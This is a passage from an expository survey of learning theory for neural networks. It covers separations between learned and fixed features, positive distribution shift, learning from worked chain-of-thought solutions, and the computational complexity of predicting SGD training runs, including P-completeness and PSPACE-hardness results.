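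*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) answers no to the corresponding question for statistical query learning. The inputs consist of $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits. Each block has a hidden condition that requires certain bits to have certain values, and the label is positive if at least one block meets its condition. Any fixed list must contain at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ features, whereas a statistical query learner needs only $2^{m^{2/3}}$ queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

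*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class in about the same time. During training, a single gradient step changes every hidden weight by the sign of its gradient, and SGD then adjusts only the output weights.

The first stage turns some hidden units into counters. The network receives every bit together with its opposite, so the number of 1s in each block is always the same. Noise in the hidden biases leaves some units active on only a few positive examples. For each of these units, the gradient step adds 1 to the weight on every entry that is 1 in at least one of those examples. The unit's total on a new input is therefore lower by one for each entry that is 1 there but was 0 in all of those examples. If the examples met the block's hidden condition, every entry that would violate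 it by being 1 was 0, so the unit counts violations, possibly along with some irrelevant entries. The second stage combines these counters into a prediction.

The advantage over fixed features appears only for very large inputs. The bound on training time is $\exp(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon)))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. If all hidden constants were 1 and $\varepsilon$ were $0.1$, the bound would fall below $2^m$ only at about $m=300$ million, where the input has more than $10^{25}$ bits.

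Barzilai considers the open question settled, but his network does not fit the version in *VALG*, which specifies a fully connected network and ordinary SGD. Each of his hidden units takes input from only one block, and this wiring matches the structure of the class. The result does show that gradient training can learn useful features under every input distribution, but it is not evidence of universality, because statistical query learners can also learn this class.

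### What nobody has proved

Most researchers expect that SGD on standard networks cannot learn dense parities in polynomial time, even with small batches and correct labels. Barzilai calls this "strongly believed", and Shoshani and Shamir conjecture it for an extremely broad class of architectures. Nobody has proved it, even under a cryptographic assumption.

None of the results above covers this case. The bounds for population gradients extend only to large batches, and ordinary networks have more than enough memory. Shoshani and Shamir's method requires noise that is equally strong in all directions, whereas the randomness of SGD depends on the current weights. The cryptographic argument needs noisy labels, because parities are easy to learn from correct ones. Symmetry alone doesn't settle the question either, because it implies only that a network able to learn one dense parity could learn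 all the others of the same size, and Gaussian elimination does that in polynomial time.

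## Can well-chosen data make a standard network learn hard functions?

The failures on dense parities in the previous section all involve uniformly random training inputs. With other training inputs, a standard network can learn such a parity and then label uniform inputs correctly. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect positive distribution shift, a term from a 2025 paper by Medvedev, Lyu, Li and Srebro on the proportions for mixing training data from several domains. In the 2026 paper, training inputs come from a distribution $D'$ and test inputs from another, $D$. The target function labels both, though some training labels may be flipped at random. Medvedev and colleagues ask when a deliberate mismatch between the two distributions helps, whereas researchers usually regard mismatch as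 a nuisance, for instance when a pedestrian detector trained in California has to work in New York. For parities the benefit is purely computational, because a modest number of uniform examples already determines the hidden subset.

### How biased bits reveal the hidden subset

The earlier four-bit parity with hidden subset $\{1,3,4\}$ has the label $x_1x_3x_4$ when we write the bits as $\pm1$. If each training bit is $+1$ three quarters of the time, independently of the others, each bit averages 0.5.

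The correlation between bit 1 and the label is the average of their product. Since $x_1^2=1$, this product is $x_3x_4$, which averages $0.5^2=0.25$. Bits 3 and 4 give the same value. For bit 2, which is irrelevant, the product is $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, which averages only $0.5^4=0.0625$. The larger correlations therefore distinguish the three relevant bits from bit 2, whereas under uniform inputs all four correlations are zero.

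With $k$ relevant bits and an average of $\mu$ per bit, the correlation is $\mu^{k-1}$ for a relevant bit and $\mu^{k+1}$ for any other:

| Average of each bit | 3 relevant bits (relevant / other) | 25 relevant bits (relevant / other) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.0625 | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ / $1.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.375 / 0.346 |

A large subset requires a strong bias. If each bit averages 0.96, it is $-1$ only 2% of the time, so a 50-bit input contains one $-1$ on average. About 37% of inputs contain exactly one $-1$, and the label of such an input shows whether the position of the $-1$ belongs to the subset.

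Medvedev and colleagues use this to learn parities over $d$ bits from noisy labels. Half of their training inputs are uniform, and in the other half each bit is $-1$ with probability $1/d$. The algorithm estimates every bit's correlation with the label, sets a threshold midway between the smallest and the largest estimate, and outputs the parity over the bits above the threshold. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, all the correlations shrink by a factor of $1-2\eta$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error, the algorithm needs

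$$m=O\!\left(\frac{d^2\log(2d/\varepsilon)}{(1-2\eta)^2}\right)$$

examples and about $d$ times as many computing steps. For 25 relevant bits among 50, 5% wrong labels and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the constants in the proof give about 3.4 million examples. Under uniform inputs, this is the noisy parity problem whose hardness the previous section's cryptographic argument assumes.

The algorithm recovers the subset of relevant bits, so its prediction is correct on any test distribution. As printed, it fails when all or none of the bits are relevant, because the correlations are then equal, but one can check those two cases separately.

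The algorithm uses only averages, each accurate to within about $1/d$, so a statistical query learner could run it. Large batches therefore do no harm here, although they hide a parity when the inputs are uniform.

### What ordinary training achieves

Medvedev and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on a parity of 25 out of 50 bits, with 0%, 2% or 5% of the labels flipped. The network had 1,024 hidden units and standard random starting weights. They trained both layers together for up to a million steps, each on a batch of 64 fresh examples. The network learned to label uniform inputs when half of its training inputs were uniform and half had bits averaging 0.96, but not when all of them were uniform.

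Training on biased inputs alone did not work either. What the network learned did not carry over to uniform inputs, probably because biased inputs rarely contain more than a few $-1$s, whereas a uniform input contains about 25.

Their theorem about gradient descent covers a modified procedure on a two-layer ReLU network with $4d+6$ hidden units. The first-layer weights start at zero and take a single gradient step, with a penalty just large enough to cancel the weaker correlations. Each active unit then adds up the relevant bits and ignores the rest. That sum determines the parity, so the network can learn it by training only the output weights. Setting the penalty requires knowing how many bits are relevant. The bound on the number of examples grows as $d^9$, which for 50 bits is $2\times10^{15}$ before constants. The experiment used at most 64 million. No one has yet proved that the ordinary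 procedure works.

Biased inputs help with other functions too. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) studies functions that depend on only a few of the $d$ input bits. If each bit has its own random bias, a form of SGD on a two-layer ReLU network can learn any such function from about $d^2$ examples. The guarantee applies to test inputs with the same biases. Medvedev and colleagues mixed in uniform inputs to extend the result to uniform test inputs and noisy labels, up to constants that depend on the number of relevant bits. In their experiments with a function of seven bits, the advantage over uniform training grew with input length.

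### Choosing inputs without knowing the target

Anyone can prepare biased inputs without knowing the hidden subset, but someone has to supply the correct labels, so biased data does not help a learner who can only observe uniform examples.

Learning theorists have long studied learners that can ask for the label of any input they choose, a request called a membership query. Medvedev and colleagues show that choosing a training distribution without knowing the target, possibly at random, is essentially as powerful as making a list of membership queries in advance. A learner with query access can draw inputs from the chosen distribution and ask for their labels. Conversely, a uniform distribution over a list of queries will produce all of them after enough draws.

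This equivalence limits what such data can do. The pseudorandom functions described earlier have small circuits, and they stay unpredictable even to someone who can choose inputs and see their labels. If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, no distribution chosen without knowing the secret key makes these functions learnable. A method that works for every small circuit must therefore let the training distribution depend on the target.

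### When the data contains the answer

Medvedev and colleagues prove that this dependence is sufficient. For any input length $d$ and circuit size $s$, they construct one network with fixed starting weights and a fixed learning rate. For every function computed by a circuit of at most $s$ gates, there is a training distribution from which SGD on this network learns the function, even with noisy labels. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in $d$, $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

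The proof encodes a description of the circuit in how often each input appears. It assigns each of the description's $r$ bits its own input string. String $i$ appears with probability $2/(5r)$ if bit $i$ is 0 and $3/(5r)$ if it is 1, and one extra string takes up the remaining probability. With $r=1{,}000$, a million draws contain each bit's string about 400 or about 600 times, so the learner can read a bit by checking whether its string appears more than 500 times. The learner then reconstructs the circuit from the bits and evaluates it on new inputs.

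In the full construction, half of the training inputs carry the code and the other half come from the test distribution, so low training error implies low test error. Because the examples are drawn independently, the message has to be encoded in how often they appear rather than in their order. An emulating network counts these occurrences and decodes the message.

The paper describes this as a form of "cheating". The learner never looks at a label, so label noise does not affect it, and only someone who already had the circuit could construct the distribution. The paper also points out that requiring gradient descent loses its meaning if the network may be an emulating one, because SGD then just runs a decoder. The theorem is there mainly to show what a better question would have to exclude.

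They leave open whether a standard network, with a common activation and random starting weights that do not depend on the target, can do the same. The question is whether every function that a network of size $s$ can compute has a training distribution from which SGD on a standard network learns it in polynomial time. A standard network has no built-in decoder, so the data would presumably have to make the labels themselves easier to fit.

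The cryptographic argument against standard networks leaves open whether well-chosen data can make them learn hard functions, because an attacker who does not know the secret cannot draw training examples from a distribution tailored to that secret.

For parities, the paper gives a partial positive answer, building on earlier work by Amit Daniely and Eran Malach. In half of the training inputs, all the relevant bits are equal. If the number of relevant bits is odd, each of them has a correlation of $1/2$ with the label, and every other bit has zero correlation. A two-layer ReLU network trained on this data one layer at a time learns the parity, and the result holds for any test distribution.

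### Learning from worked solutions

Someone who knows how to compute the target function can also give the learner the intermediate results. This is common in training language models, which predict the next token (a word or symbol), append it to the text and repeat. Malach (2023) proves in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even linear predictors can learn any efficiently computable function when trained on such intermediate results.

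A small example shows why intermediate results help. No linear threshold function computes the parity of two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, written here as 0 or 1. But suppose that the model first outputs a token $z$, which is 1 if $x_1+x_2\ge1.5$ and 0 otherwise, and then outputs 1 if

$$x_1+x_2-2z\ \ge\ 0.5 .$$

For the input 11, $z$ is 1 and the final answer is 0. For 10 and 01, $z$ is 0 and the answer is 1. Both steps are linear thresholds, and the second can use $z$, the result of the first, because $z$ is now part of the text.

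In the same way, a circuit of $T$ threshold gates can be written as a sequence of $T$ tokens, one for each gate's output, and $T$ is polynomial for any polynomial-time computation. If the training sequences contain every gate's output, learning the circuit splits into $T$ linear classification problems. Efficient methods can solve these, including SGD if a sufficient margin separates the two classes.

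In this result, the training data supplies the program that Abbe and Sandon had to build into the network's wiring, so it needs no emulating network. But the data must include a complete record of the computation for every training input, which only someone who can already do the computation can provide. That person also knows in advance what successful training will produce, so this kind of universality does not make the outcome mysterious.

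Malach measures supervision by the number of intermediate tokens. A linear predictor needs on the order of $\log n$ of them for a parity over $n$ bits. After training on fully written-out calculations, a simple network without attention (which transformers use to look up earlier tokens) got 96.9% of new four-digit multiplications exactly right.

Malach's theorem uses a separate predictor for each step, so the number of examples grows at least in proportion to the length of the computation. A language model applies the same weights at every step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of examples can then depend on the length of the program instead of its running time.

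They consider Turing machines with $S$ internal states that run for $T$ steps. Each training sequence lists, for every step, the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. From this history, the learner can work out which symbol the machine reads next, so every step reveals one entry of the machine's transition table, which has only $3S$ entries. For 100 states, 1% error and 99% confidence, their bound on the number of training examples is about 385,000, whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion. The training time still grows with the number of steps.

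The learner in this theorem fills in a table and does not use gradient descent. Joshi and colleagues explain how attention could perform the required lookups, but they do not prove that SGD would train a transformer to do so.

They also show that a learner may need to see the intermediate steps to learn efficiently. Suppose a model applies one linear threshold function repeatedly, and the learner sees only the inputs and final answers. The data may contain enough information to learn the final answers, but no polynomial-time algorithm can do so if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn. When the learner also sees the steps, linear programming solves the same problem efficiently.

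For some classes of predictors, the bounds of Joshi and colleagues still grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) remove this growth in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* by training several predictors on random resamples of the demonstrations and choosing each token by vote. When there are only two possible tokens, learning to reproduce an entire solution then takes no more demonstrations, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict one token.

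### Removing the steps again

A model trained on worked solutions has to write out the steps before it can answer. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies training schedules that gradually remove the steps until the model answers directly, which the paper calls internalisation.

Their theorem is about parities. For the hidden subset $\{1,3,4\}$ and the input 1011, the parity of bit 1 is 1, that of bits 1 and 3 is 0, and that of all three is 1. In the first phase, the model learns to continue 1011 with 1, 0, 1. The second phase omits the first 1, so the model must produce the 0 directly from the input. The third phase also omits the 0, so the model must produce the final 1 directly. In each phase, the model only has to add one more bit to a sum it already computes.

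Learning the parity of $k$ relevant bits among $d$ takes $k$ phases. Each phase takes on the order of $d$ gradient steps on a batch of about $d^3$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With high probability, the final model computes this parity for every input in a single step.

The model is a one-layer transformer, simplified in ways that make the task considerably easier. Its fixed activation function is 0 at even integers and 1 at odd ones, so training only has to find which bits to add. The procedure also rounds the weights to integers after each phase, although the paper reports that experiments succeed without this. The trainer must know the hidden subset to write down the partial results.

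Tsilivis and colleagues also ran experiments with more conventional transformers, on tasks such as adding up to 25 numbers modulo $n$. Training failed with final answers alone but succeeded when the data included all the intermediate sums. Removing the sums one by one often produced a model that answered correctly without them. But with the same settings, some random seeds led to high accuracy and others to accuracy no better than guessing.

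Even successful runs often lost accuracy on sequences whose totals were unlike those in training, and accuracy fell further as more steps were removed. These models had evidently replaced the demonstrated procedure with a shortcut that worked on typical inputs. So even complete demonstrations do not determine what a model will do once the steps are removed.

Another of their experiments comes close to the open question about standard networks. A two-layer ReLU network had to learn a parity of 12 bits out of 25, with 10% of the labels flipped. During training it received 11 extra inputs, or hints, containing the partial parities. The training schedule set these to zero one after another, and none were used in the test. The network learned the parity with this schedule, but not when trained directly without hints. It also succeeded when trained on a single mixture of examples from all the stages,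 in random order.

The outputs of a circuit's gates could serve as such hints for any circuit. Supplying them would be a far more natural way to let the data depend on the target than hiding a code in input frequencies. However, the hints enlarge the input, so the experiment does not strictly fit Medvedev and colleagues' definition. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested hints of this type only on parities.

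## Can a training run be predicted faster than by running it?

With the same settings, some of Tsilivis and colleagues' training runs reached high accuracy and others did no better than guessing, depending on the random seed. Once we fix the seed too, a run has only one possible result, which anyone can find by carrying out the run. In the formal prediction problem, we are given the network, the starting weights, the training examples in order, the learning rate, the random seed, the number of steps $T$ and one test input, and must decide whether the trained network's output on that input is positive.

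SGD takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, so 100,000 steps on a network with a million weights take about $6\times10^{11}$ operations if each step uses one example. We assume that the number of steps, $T$, is at most polynomial in the size of the rest of the input, as it must be if every step uses a fresh example. Running the training then solves the problem in polynomial time, and the remaining question is whether there is a faster method.

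Some runs have one. The one-weight network $f_w(x)=wx$ from the beginning, trained repeatedly on the example $x=1$, $y=1$ with learning rate 0.1, closes a tenth of the remaining gap at every step. Its weight after $T$ steps is

$$w^{(T)}=1-0.9^{T}.$$

For $T=1{,}000$, repeated squaring computes $0.9^{1000}$ with 14 multiplications instead of 1,000 training steps. A general shortcut would have to work for every network, including those that emulate other algorithms.

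### The cost of a single step

Counting arithmetic operations can be misleading, because operations on longer numbers take more time. Suppose each unit in a chain squares its input, and the first input is 3. After 10 units the result is $3^{1024}$, which has 1,624 binary digits. After 60 units it has about $1.8\times10^{18}$. In a chain of ReLU units, each multiplication by a 10-digit weight adds about 10 digits, so 60 units add about 600.

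In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) formalize this difference as a theorem about gradients. They allow only rational numbers and count bit operations. If the activation is a polynomial of degree 2 or higher, it is hard even to decide whether one entry of the gradient is positive.

Their proof starts from a short list of instructions, called a straight-line program, that begins with the number 1 and repeatedly adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier results. A list of 100 instructions can define a number with far too many digits to write down, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether the final number is positive. A network with squaring units can follow such a list, because

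$$xy=\tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big),$$

and Doron-Arad and Mossel derive a similar formula for every other non-linear polynomial. Let $N$ be the final number. They add one more edge, with weight $w=0$, from the unit that computes $N$ to a new output unit, and use one example with input 1 and label $-1$. The loss is $\tfrac12(wN+1)^2$, and its derivative at $w=0$ is exactly $N$. To know which way SGD will move this weight, one has to know the sign of $N$.

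An efficient randomised algorithm for the sign would also solve every problem in NP efficiently, if a conjecture about computing the distinct factors of a polynomial is true. Finding a chosen binary digit of the gradient entry is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This result needs no conjecture. Both results hold even if every value inside the network lies between fixed bounds, because the difficulty comes from the number of digits, not the size of the numbers.

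With ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, a computer can find the exact gradient in polynomial time by standard backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the loss. A gradient step also takes polynomial time with other activations, including polynomials, if every unit rounds its output to a fixed number of digits and the rule for its derivative is quick to compute. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that software already computes smooth activations this way. They also caution that their hard networks are worst cases, and that very large or very small gradients in practice need not be hard to compute.

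The theorem about ReLU covers one step. Over many steps, exact arithmetic can become infeasible with ReLU as well. Take the network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with both weights starting at $\tfrac12$, and train it on $x=1$, $y=1$ with learning rate $\tfrac18$. Each step replaces $a$ by

$$a-\tfrac18(aw-1)\,w,$$

and $w$ changes in the same way. The product $aw^2$ has three times as many digits after the binary point as $a$ or $w$, so the number of digits at least triples with every step. After 40 steps it exceeds $10^{19}$, although the weights themselves are just approaching 1.

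Real training avoids this because the computer rounds the weights after each update. The run to be predicted is therefore the rounded one, and a correct prediction must account for any rounding errors that affect the output. In the hardness results for exact gradients, the run itself would take too long, so they are not examples of a run that is easy to carry out but hard to predict.

### P-completeness and parallel computing

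Abbe and Sandon's claim that SGD training is P-complete rests on a more general version of their noise-tolerant construction. Let $A$ be any polynomial-time algorithm that reads a string of bits and returns one bit. Abbe and Sandon state that for every polynomial number of steps there is a network, a learning rate and a polynomially small noise level such that, after training on any sequence of examples, the network responds to a test input with the result of applying $A$ to the whole sequence and the test input, with high probability. The labels need not follow any rule.

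P-completeness mainly concerns parallel computing. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. For a million-bit input, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too, which hardly any theorist expects. So unless P = NC, no parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can predict every training run that quickly.

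The one-weight network shows what such a speed-up looks like when it exists. On a fresh example $(x_t,y_t)$, SGD changes the weight to

$$(1-\gamma x_t^2)\,w+\gamma x_t y_t .$$

This has the form $\alpha w+\beta$, and two successive updates of this form combine into one of the same form. We can therefore merge the first update with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, without knowing $w$ at any step. With 512 processors, 1,024 updates become 512 after one round, 256 after the next, and a single update after ten. The total arithmetic does not fall, since we still need 1,023 mergers. For networks with hidden layers, the combined effect of many updates generally has no such compact formula. P-completeness implies that no method can give this kind of speedup for all networks, unless P = NC.

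The claim of P-completeness has a small gap. The usual definition requires a translation from other problems that uses only a logarithmic amount of working memory. If the translation could use polynomial time instead, it could solve the original problem itself and output a trivial training run with the same answer, so the concept would be almost empty. Abbe and Sandon mention only that a computer can build their network in polynomial time. The gap should be easy to close, because the circuit for a Turing machine repeats one small block many times, each gate becomes one vertex, and the memory units are copies of a single design.

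It is less clear how much of the hardness comes from training. In the noise-tolerant network, training only stores the examples, and the circuit runs the whole algorithm in the final evaluation. Evaluating a large network is P-complete even without training, because a network can contain any circuit. The noise-free network is a better example of hard training, because each SGD step rewrites the memory and the next step depends on the result. Even a modest network can therefore carry out a very long computation over a run.

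P-completeness does not directly limit the total amount of work. Evaluating a circuit is P-complete, but it takes only one operation per gate, which is about as fast as reading the circuit's description. Multiplying two matrices is easy to spread over many processors, but nobody knows a method whose total work is proportional to the number of entries. P-completeness is therefore compatible with a predictor that needs a thousandth of the operations of training. It is also compatible with a parallel predictor that takes $\sqrt T$ rounds instead of $T$, since $\sqrt T$ grows faster than any power of $\log T$.

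For a single step of full-batch training, there is a limit on total work. Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017), in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove that computing the gradient of a ReLU network with $n$ units over $m$ examples takes time at least

$$(nm)^{1-o(1)}$$

if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis concerns the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It implies that, for long formulas, no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all combinations. For 10,000 units and a million examples, $nm$ is $10^{10}$, so nobody should expect a general method that computes such gradients with, say, a million operations. However, a predictor doesn't have to compute gradients at all. The theorem also leaves open whether the result of $T$ steps could be found with much less than $T$ times the work of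 one.

### A predictor that refutes itself

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, applies to the total work over a whole run. It states that a computer with more time can solve more problems. For any reasonable time limit $f(n)$, a Turing machine can solve some problem in time on the order of $f(n)\log f(n)$ that no Turing machine can solve in time growing more slowly than $f(n)$. For example, some problems can be solved in $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$.

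The proof uses a program that does the opposite of whatever someone predicts about it. Let $L$ be the length of a program's text, and set a time limit of $T=L^3$ steps. For a text of 10,000 characters, $T$ is $10^{12}$. Suppose that a program $H$ can take the text of any program $M$ and work out, in much less than $T$ steps, whether $M$ answers "yes" within $T$ steps when its input is its own text. The contradiction then takes five steps:

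1. Write a new program $D$ that accepts the text of any program $M$ as its input.
2. Let $D$ use $H$ to find out whether $M$, given its own text, will answer "yes" in time.
3. Let $D$ answer "no" if $H$ predicts "yes", and "yes" if $H$ predicts anything else.
4. Since $H$ is much faster than the limit, $D$ also finishes within $T$ steps.
5. Run $D$ on its own text. If $H$ predicts "yes", $D$ answers "no". If $H$ predicts anything else, $D$ answers "yes" in time. $H$ is wrong in both cases.

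So no such $H$ exists. Any program that answers this question correctly for every $M$ must sometimes take about as long as $M$, apart from a logarithmic factor for the overhead of running one program inside another.

Combined with Abbe and Sandon's noise-free construction, this argument limits how fast training can be predicted. Suppose a fast predictor of training runs exists. To predict the answer $M$ reaches, we can build a network whose SGD steps carry out the steps of $M$. The network doesn't need to learn anything from the data, so every step can use the same example with label $+1$. The network wrongly outputs $-1$ each time, so every attempt to write to memory succeeds and no coin flips are needed. An extra input bit marks the test input and makes the network output the answer that $M$ reached. Predicting this training run is the same as predicting $M$, so the fast predictor could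 serve as $H$, which is impossible.

This works only if the predictor receives a condensed description of the run. Writing out a network with $T$ vertices takes at least $T$ steps, so $D$ would run out of time before it could call the predictor. The predictor would also need at least $T$ steps to read the network, so the theorem would add nothing. But a short program can generate the network, which is very repetitive, and the data consist of one example, so $D$ can pass that program to the predictor instead. Practitioners also specify a network and its random starting weights with short code and a seed, although their training data usually have no short description.

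### How much speed-up remains possible

The argument shows only that predicting a training run can take as much compute as the computation the run encodes. Training can take far more compute than that, so the argument does not rule out a prediction that takes less compute than training.

A program that runs for $K$ steps may use up to $K$ cells of memory. A network that can run any such program needs about $K$ memory units, and SGD goes through the whole network at every step. If each SGD step carries out one step of the program, the training costs

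$$C=K\times K=K^2 .$$

The time hierarchy theorem rules out predictors that take far fewer than $K=\sqrt C$ operations. If training takes $10^{18}$ operations, a predictor that takes $10^9$ is still possible, and it would be a billion times faster.

The exponent depends on how the network encodes the program. Leaving out constants and the logarithmic factor in the theorem, three designs compare as follows:

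| Design | Network size | SGD steps | Training cost $C$ | Lower limit on prediction for $C=10^{18}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program step per SGD step, rewritable memory | $K$ | $K$ | $K^2$ | $10^9$ |
| One program step per SGD step, each memory unit written once | $K^2$ | $K$ | $K^3$ | $10^6$ |
| Whole program in one evaluation | $K\log K$ | 1 | $K\log K$ | about $2\times10^{16}$ |

The second design uses the noise-tolerant memory units, so the network needs a new set of them for every step of the program. The third design leaves almost no room for a speed-up, but it has hardly anything to do with training because it amounts to evaluating an enormous network whose weights never had to change.

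For the slower designs, the result of training can be predicted faster than by running it, because someone who recognises the program inside the network can run that program directly in $K$ steps. For example, to learn 100-bit parities from 120 examples, Abbe and Sandon's noise-tolerant network would contain a circuit for Gaussian elimination with on the order of a million gates. Training evaluates all of these gates for each of the 120 examples, but uses only the result of the final evaluation. Applying Gaussian elimination directly to the examples gives the same answer with about a hundredth of the work.

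Even so, prediction time must grow as runs get longer. Suppose a short program of length $n$ describes the run, and training in the first design takes $n^{20}$ steps. A predictor that is right about every such run must sometimes take about $n^{10}$ steps. We can make the exponent as large as we like, so no single polynomial in $n$ bounds the time needed to predict all polynomial-length runs. The overhead of emulation reduces the lower bound on prediction time, but the bound still grows with training time.

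A much stronger limit holds for predictors with little memory. One SGD step can carry out many steps of a program, because a circuit with on the order of $N\log N$ gates can run a program with $N$ memory cells for $N$ steps. With this design, training takes only a logarithmic factor more computation than the program it encodes, however many SGD steps there are. But $D$ contains the predictor, so the network has room for $D$ only if the predictor uses fewer than $N$ cells. A predictor with somewhat less memory than the network therefore cannot predict every run much faster than training. This argument doesn't apply to a predictor with more memory, which might store useful intermediate results.

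All these comparisons ignore constant factors. Abbe and Sandon's original network has so many memory units that no computer could carry out even one SGD step, so this version of the argument does not limit how fast any feasible run can be predicted. With their alternative activation, the constant is far less of an obstacle.

The argument also assumes that the predictor is deterministic. If the predictor uses randomness, so does $D$, and its answer can vary between runs. A training run with a fixed seed has only one result, so it no longer matches $D$, and the contradiction disappears. Nobody has proved an equally general hierarchy theorem for randomised algorithms, but most complexity theorists expect that randomness saves at most a polynomial factor in time. Even if they are right, a randomised predictor could still be much faster than training.

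## What if training cycles over the same data indefinitely?

The runs in the previous section have a polynomial number of steps, so anyone can find the outcome in polynomial time by carrying out the training. That may not work if training repeats the same examples indefinitely and the question is whether something will ever happen. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019) prove in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* that such questions can be much harder. For any computation that needs only polynomial memory, they construct a list of training examples that makes gradient descent carry out the computation as it cycles through the list in a fixed order.

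Here the program is in the data rather than in the network, where Abbe and Sandon put it, so the model can be as simple as a linear classifier.

### The model and its update rule

A soft-margin support vector machine (SVM) classifies an input $x$ by the sign of the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. Its loss on an input with label $y=\pm 1$ is the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$, which is zero when the sum has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ normally keeps the weights small.

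Online gradient descent is SGD with one example per step, except that the examples may arrive in any order, even one that an adversary has chosen. In the basic construction, the step size is 1, there is no penalty, and every label is $+1$. The update is then

$$w\ \leftarrow\ \begin{cases} w+x & \text{if } w\cdot x<1,\\ w & \text{if } w\cdot x>1.\end{cases}$$

Each example therefore works like an "if" statement in a program. It adds a fixed amount to some of the weights, but only if their current values meet a condition.

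### Computing with training examples

A weight of $+1$ stands for true, $-1$ for false, and $0$ for "unset", meaning the run has not yet computed that bit. Chatziafratis and colleagues combine examples into short groups, called gadgets, that operate on these bits. Each example has at most three non-zero entries.

The reset gadget turns a true or false bit into an unset one, using two examples that are zero everywhere except at that bit's position:

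1. The first example has the entry $-2$. If the weight is $-1$, the product is 2, which is above 1, so nothing changes. If the weight is $+1$, the product is $-2$, so the update adds $-2$ and the weight becomes $-1$.
2. The second example has the entry $+1$. The weight is now $-1$ in either case, so the product is $-1$ and the update raises the weight to 0.

The main gadget computes NAND, which is false if both inputs are true and otherwise true. NAND gates alone are enough to build any circuit. The gadget reads two bits and writes the result to a third, unset one:

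| Inputs | Start | Add $-1$ to the third | Example $(-2,-2,-2)$ | Reset the first two | Add $2$ to the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, false | $(-1,-1,0)$ | $(-1,-1,-1)$ | $(-1,-1,-1)$ | $(0,0,-1)$ | $(0,0,1)$ |
| False, true | $(-1,1,0)$ | $(-1,1,-1)$ | $(-1,1,-1)$ | $(0,0,-1)$ | $(0,0,1)$ |
| True, false | $(1,-1,0)$ | $(1,-1,-1)$ | $(1,-1,-1)$ | $(0,0,-1)$ | $(0,0,1)$ |
| True, true | $(1,1,0)$ | $(1,1,-1)$ | $(-1,-1,-3)$ | $(0,0,-3)$ | $(0,0,-1)$ |

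The product of the example $(-2,-2,-2)$ with the weights determines whether the example changes them. The product is 6 in the first row and 2 in the next two, so the weights stay the same. In the last row it is $-2$, so the update lowers all three weights by 2.

This gadget erases its inputs, which other gates may still need, so another gadget first copies each input to a spare weight. The copying takes five examples. The first has $-4$ at the bit to be copied and $+2$ at the destination, so it writes 2 to the destination if the bit is true and changes nothing if it is false. The other four restore the original bit and adjust the copy to $+1$ or $-1$.

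### One pass evaluates a circuit once

Suppose a circuit takes a string of bits and returns another string of the same length. One pass through the training examples applies the circuit once, in five stages:

1. Set any unset input bit to false. This only has an effect on the first pass, when all weights are zero.
2. Go through the gates in order. For each gate, copy its two inputs to spare weights and compute their NAND.
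3. If the output equals a chosen target string, set the first weight to $+1$. Otherwise leave it at 0.
4. Copy the output bits back to the input bits.
5. Reset all the gates.

The next pass applies the circuit to its own previous output. With $n$ input bits and $m$ gates, including those that check for the target, this takes $n+m+3$ weights and $13n+19m+4$ examples.

One example uses a circuit that adds 1 to a 100-bit binary number, with the string of 100 ones as the target. About 700 gates are enough, so the SVM has roughly 800 weights and the list has about 15,000 examples. The first pass produces the number 1, the second produces 2, and so on. The first weight stays at exactly zero for more than $10^{30}$ passes and then jumps to $+1$, so someone who watched only that weight would get no warning.

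Anyone who recognises the counter can predict this jump with a line of arithmetic. But the circuit could instead carry out one step of any other program, using the string as its memory.

### Why unlimited passes make prediction harder

The formal prediction problem is to decide, from the list of examples alone, whether the first weight ever becomes positive when training starts from zero and cycles through the list in order. Chatziafratis and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

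PSPACE, the class of those problems, contains all of NP, because a computer can try every possible solution in turn, reusing the same memory. It also contains problems that seem much harder, such as deciding which player can force a win in a version of chess on boards of any size. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but a polynomial-time method for all of PSPACE would be even more surprising than P = NP. Few theorists expect randomness to help, so the result also makes an efficient randomised predictor very unlikely.

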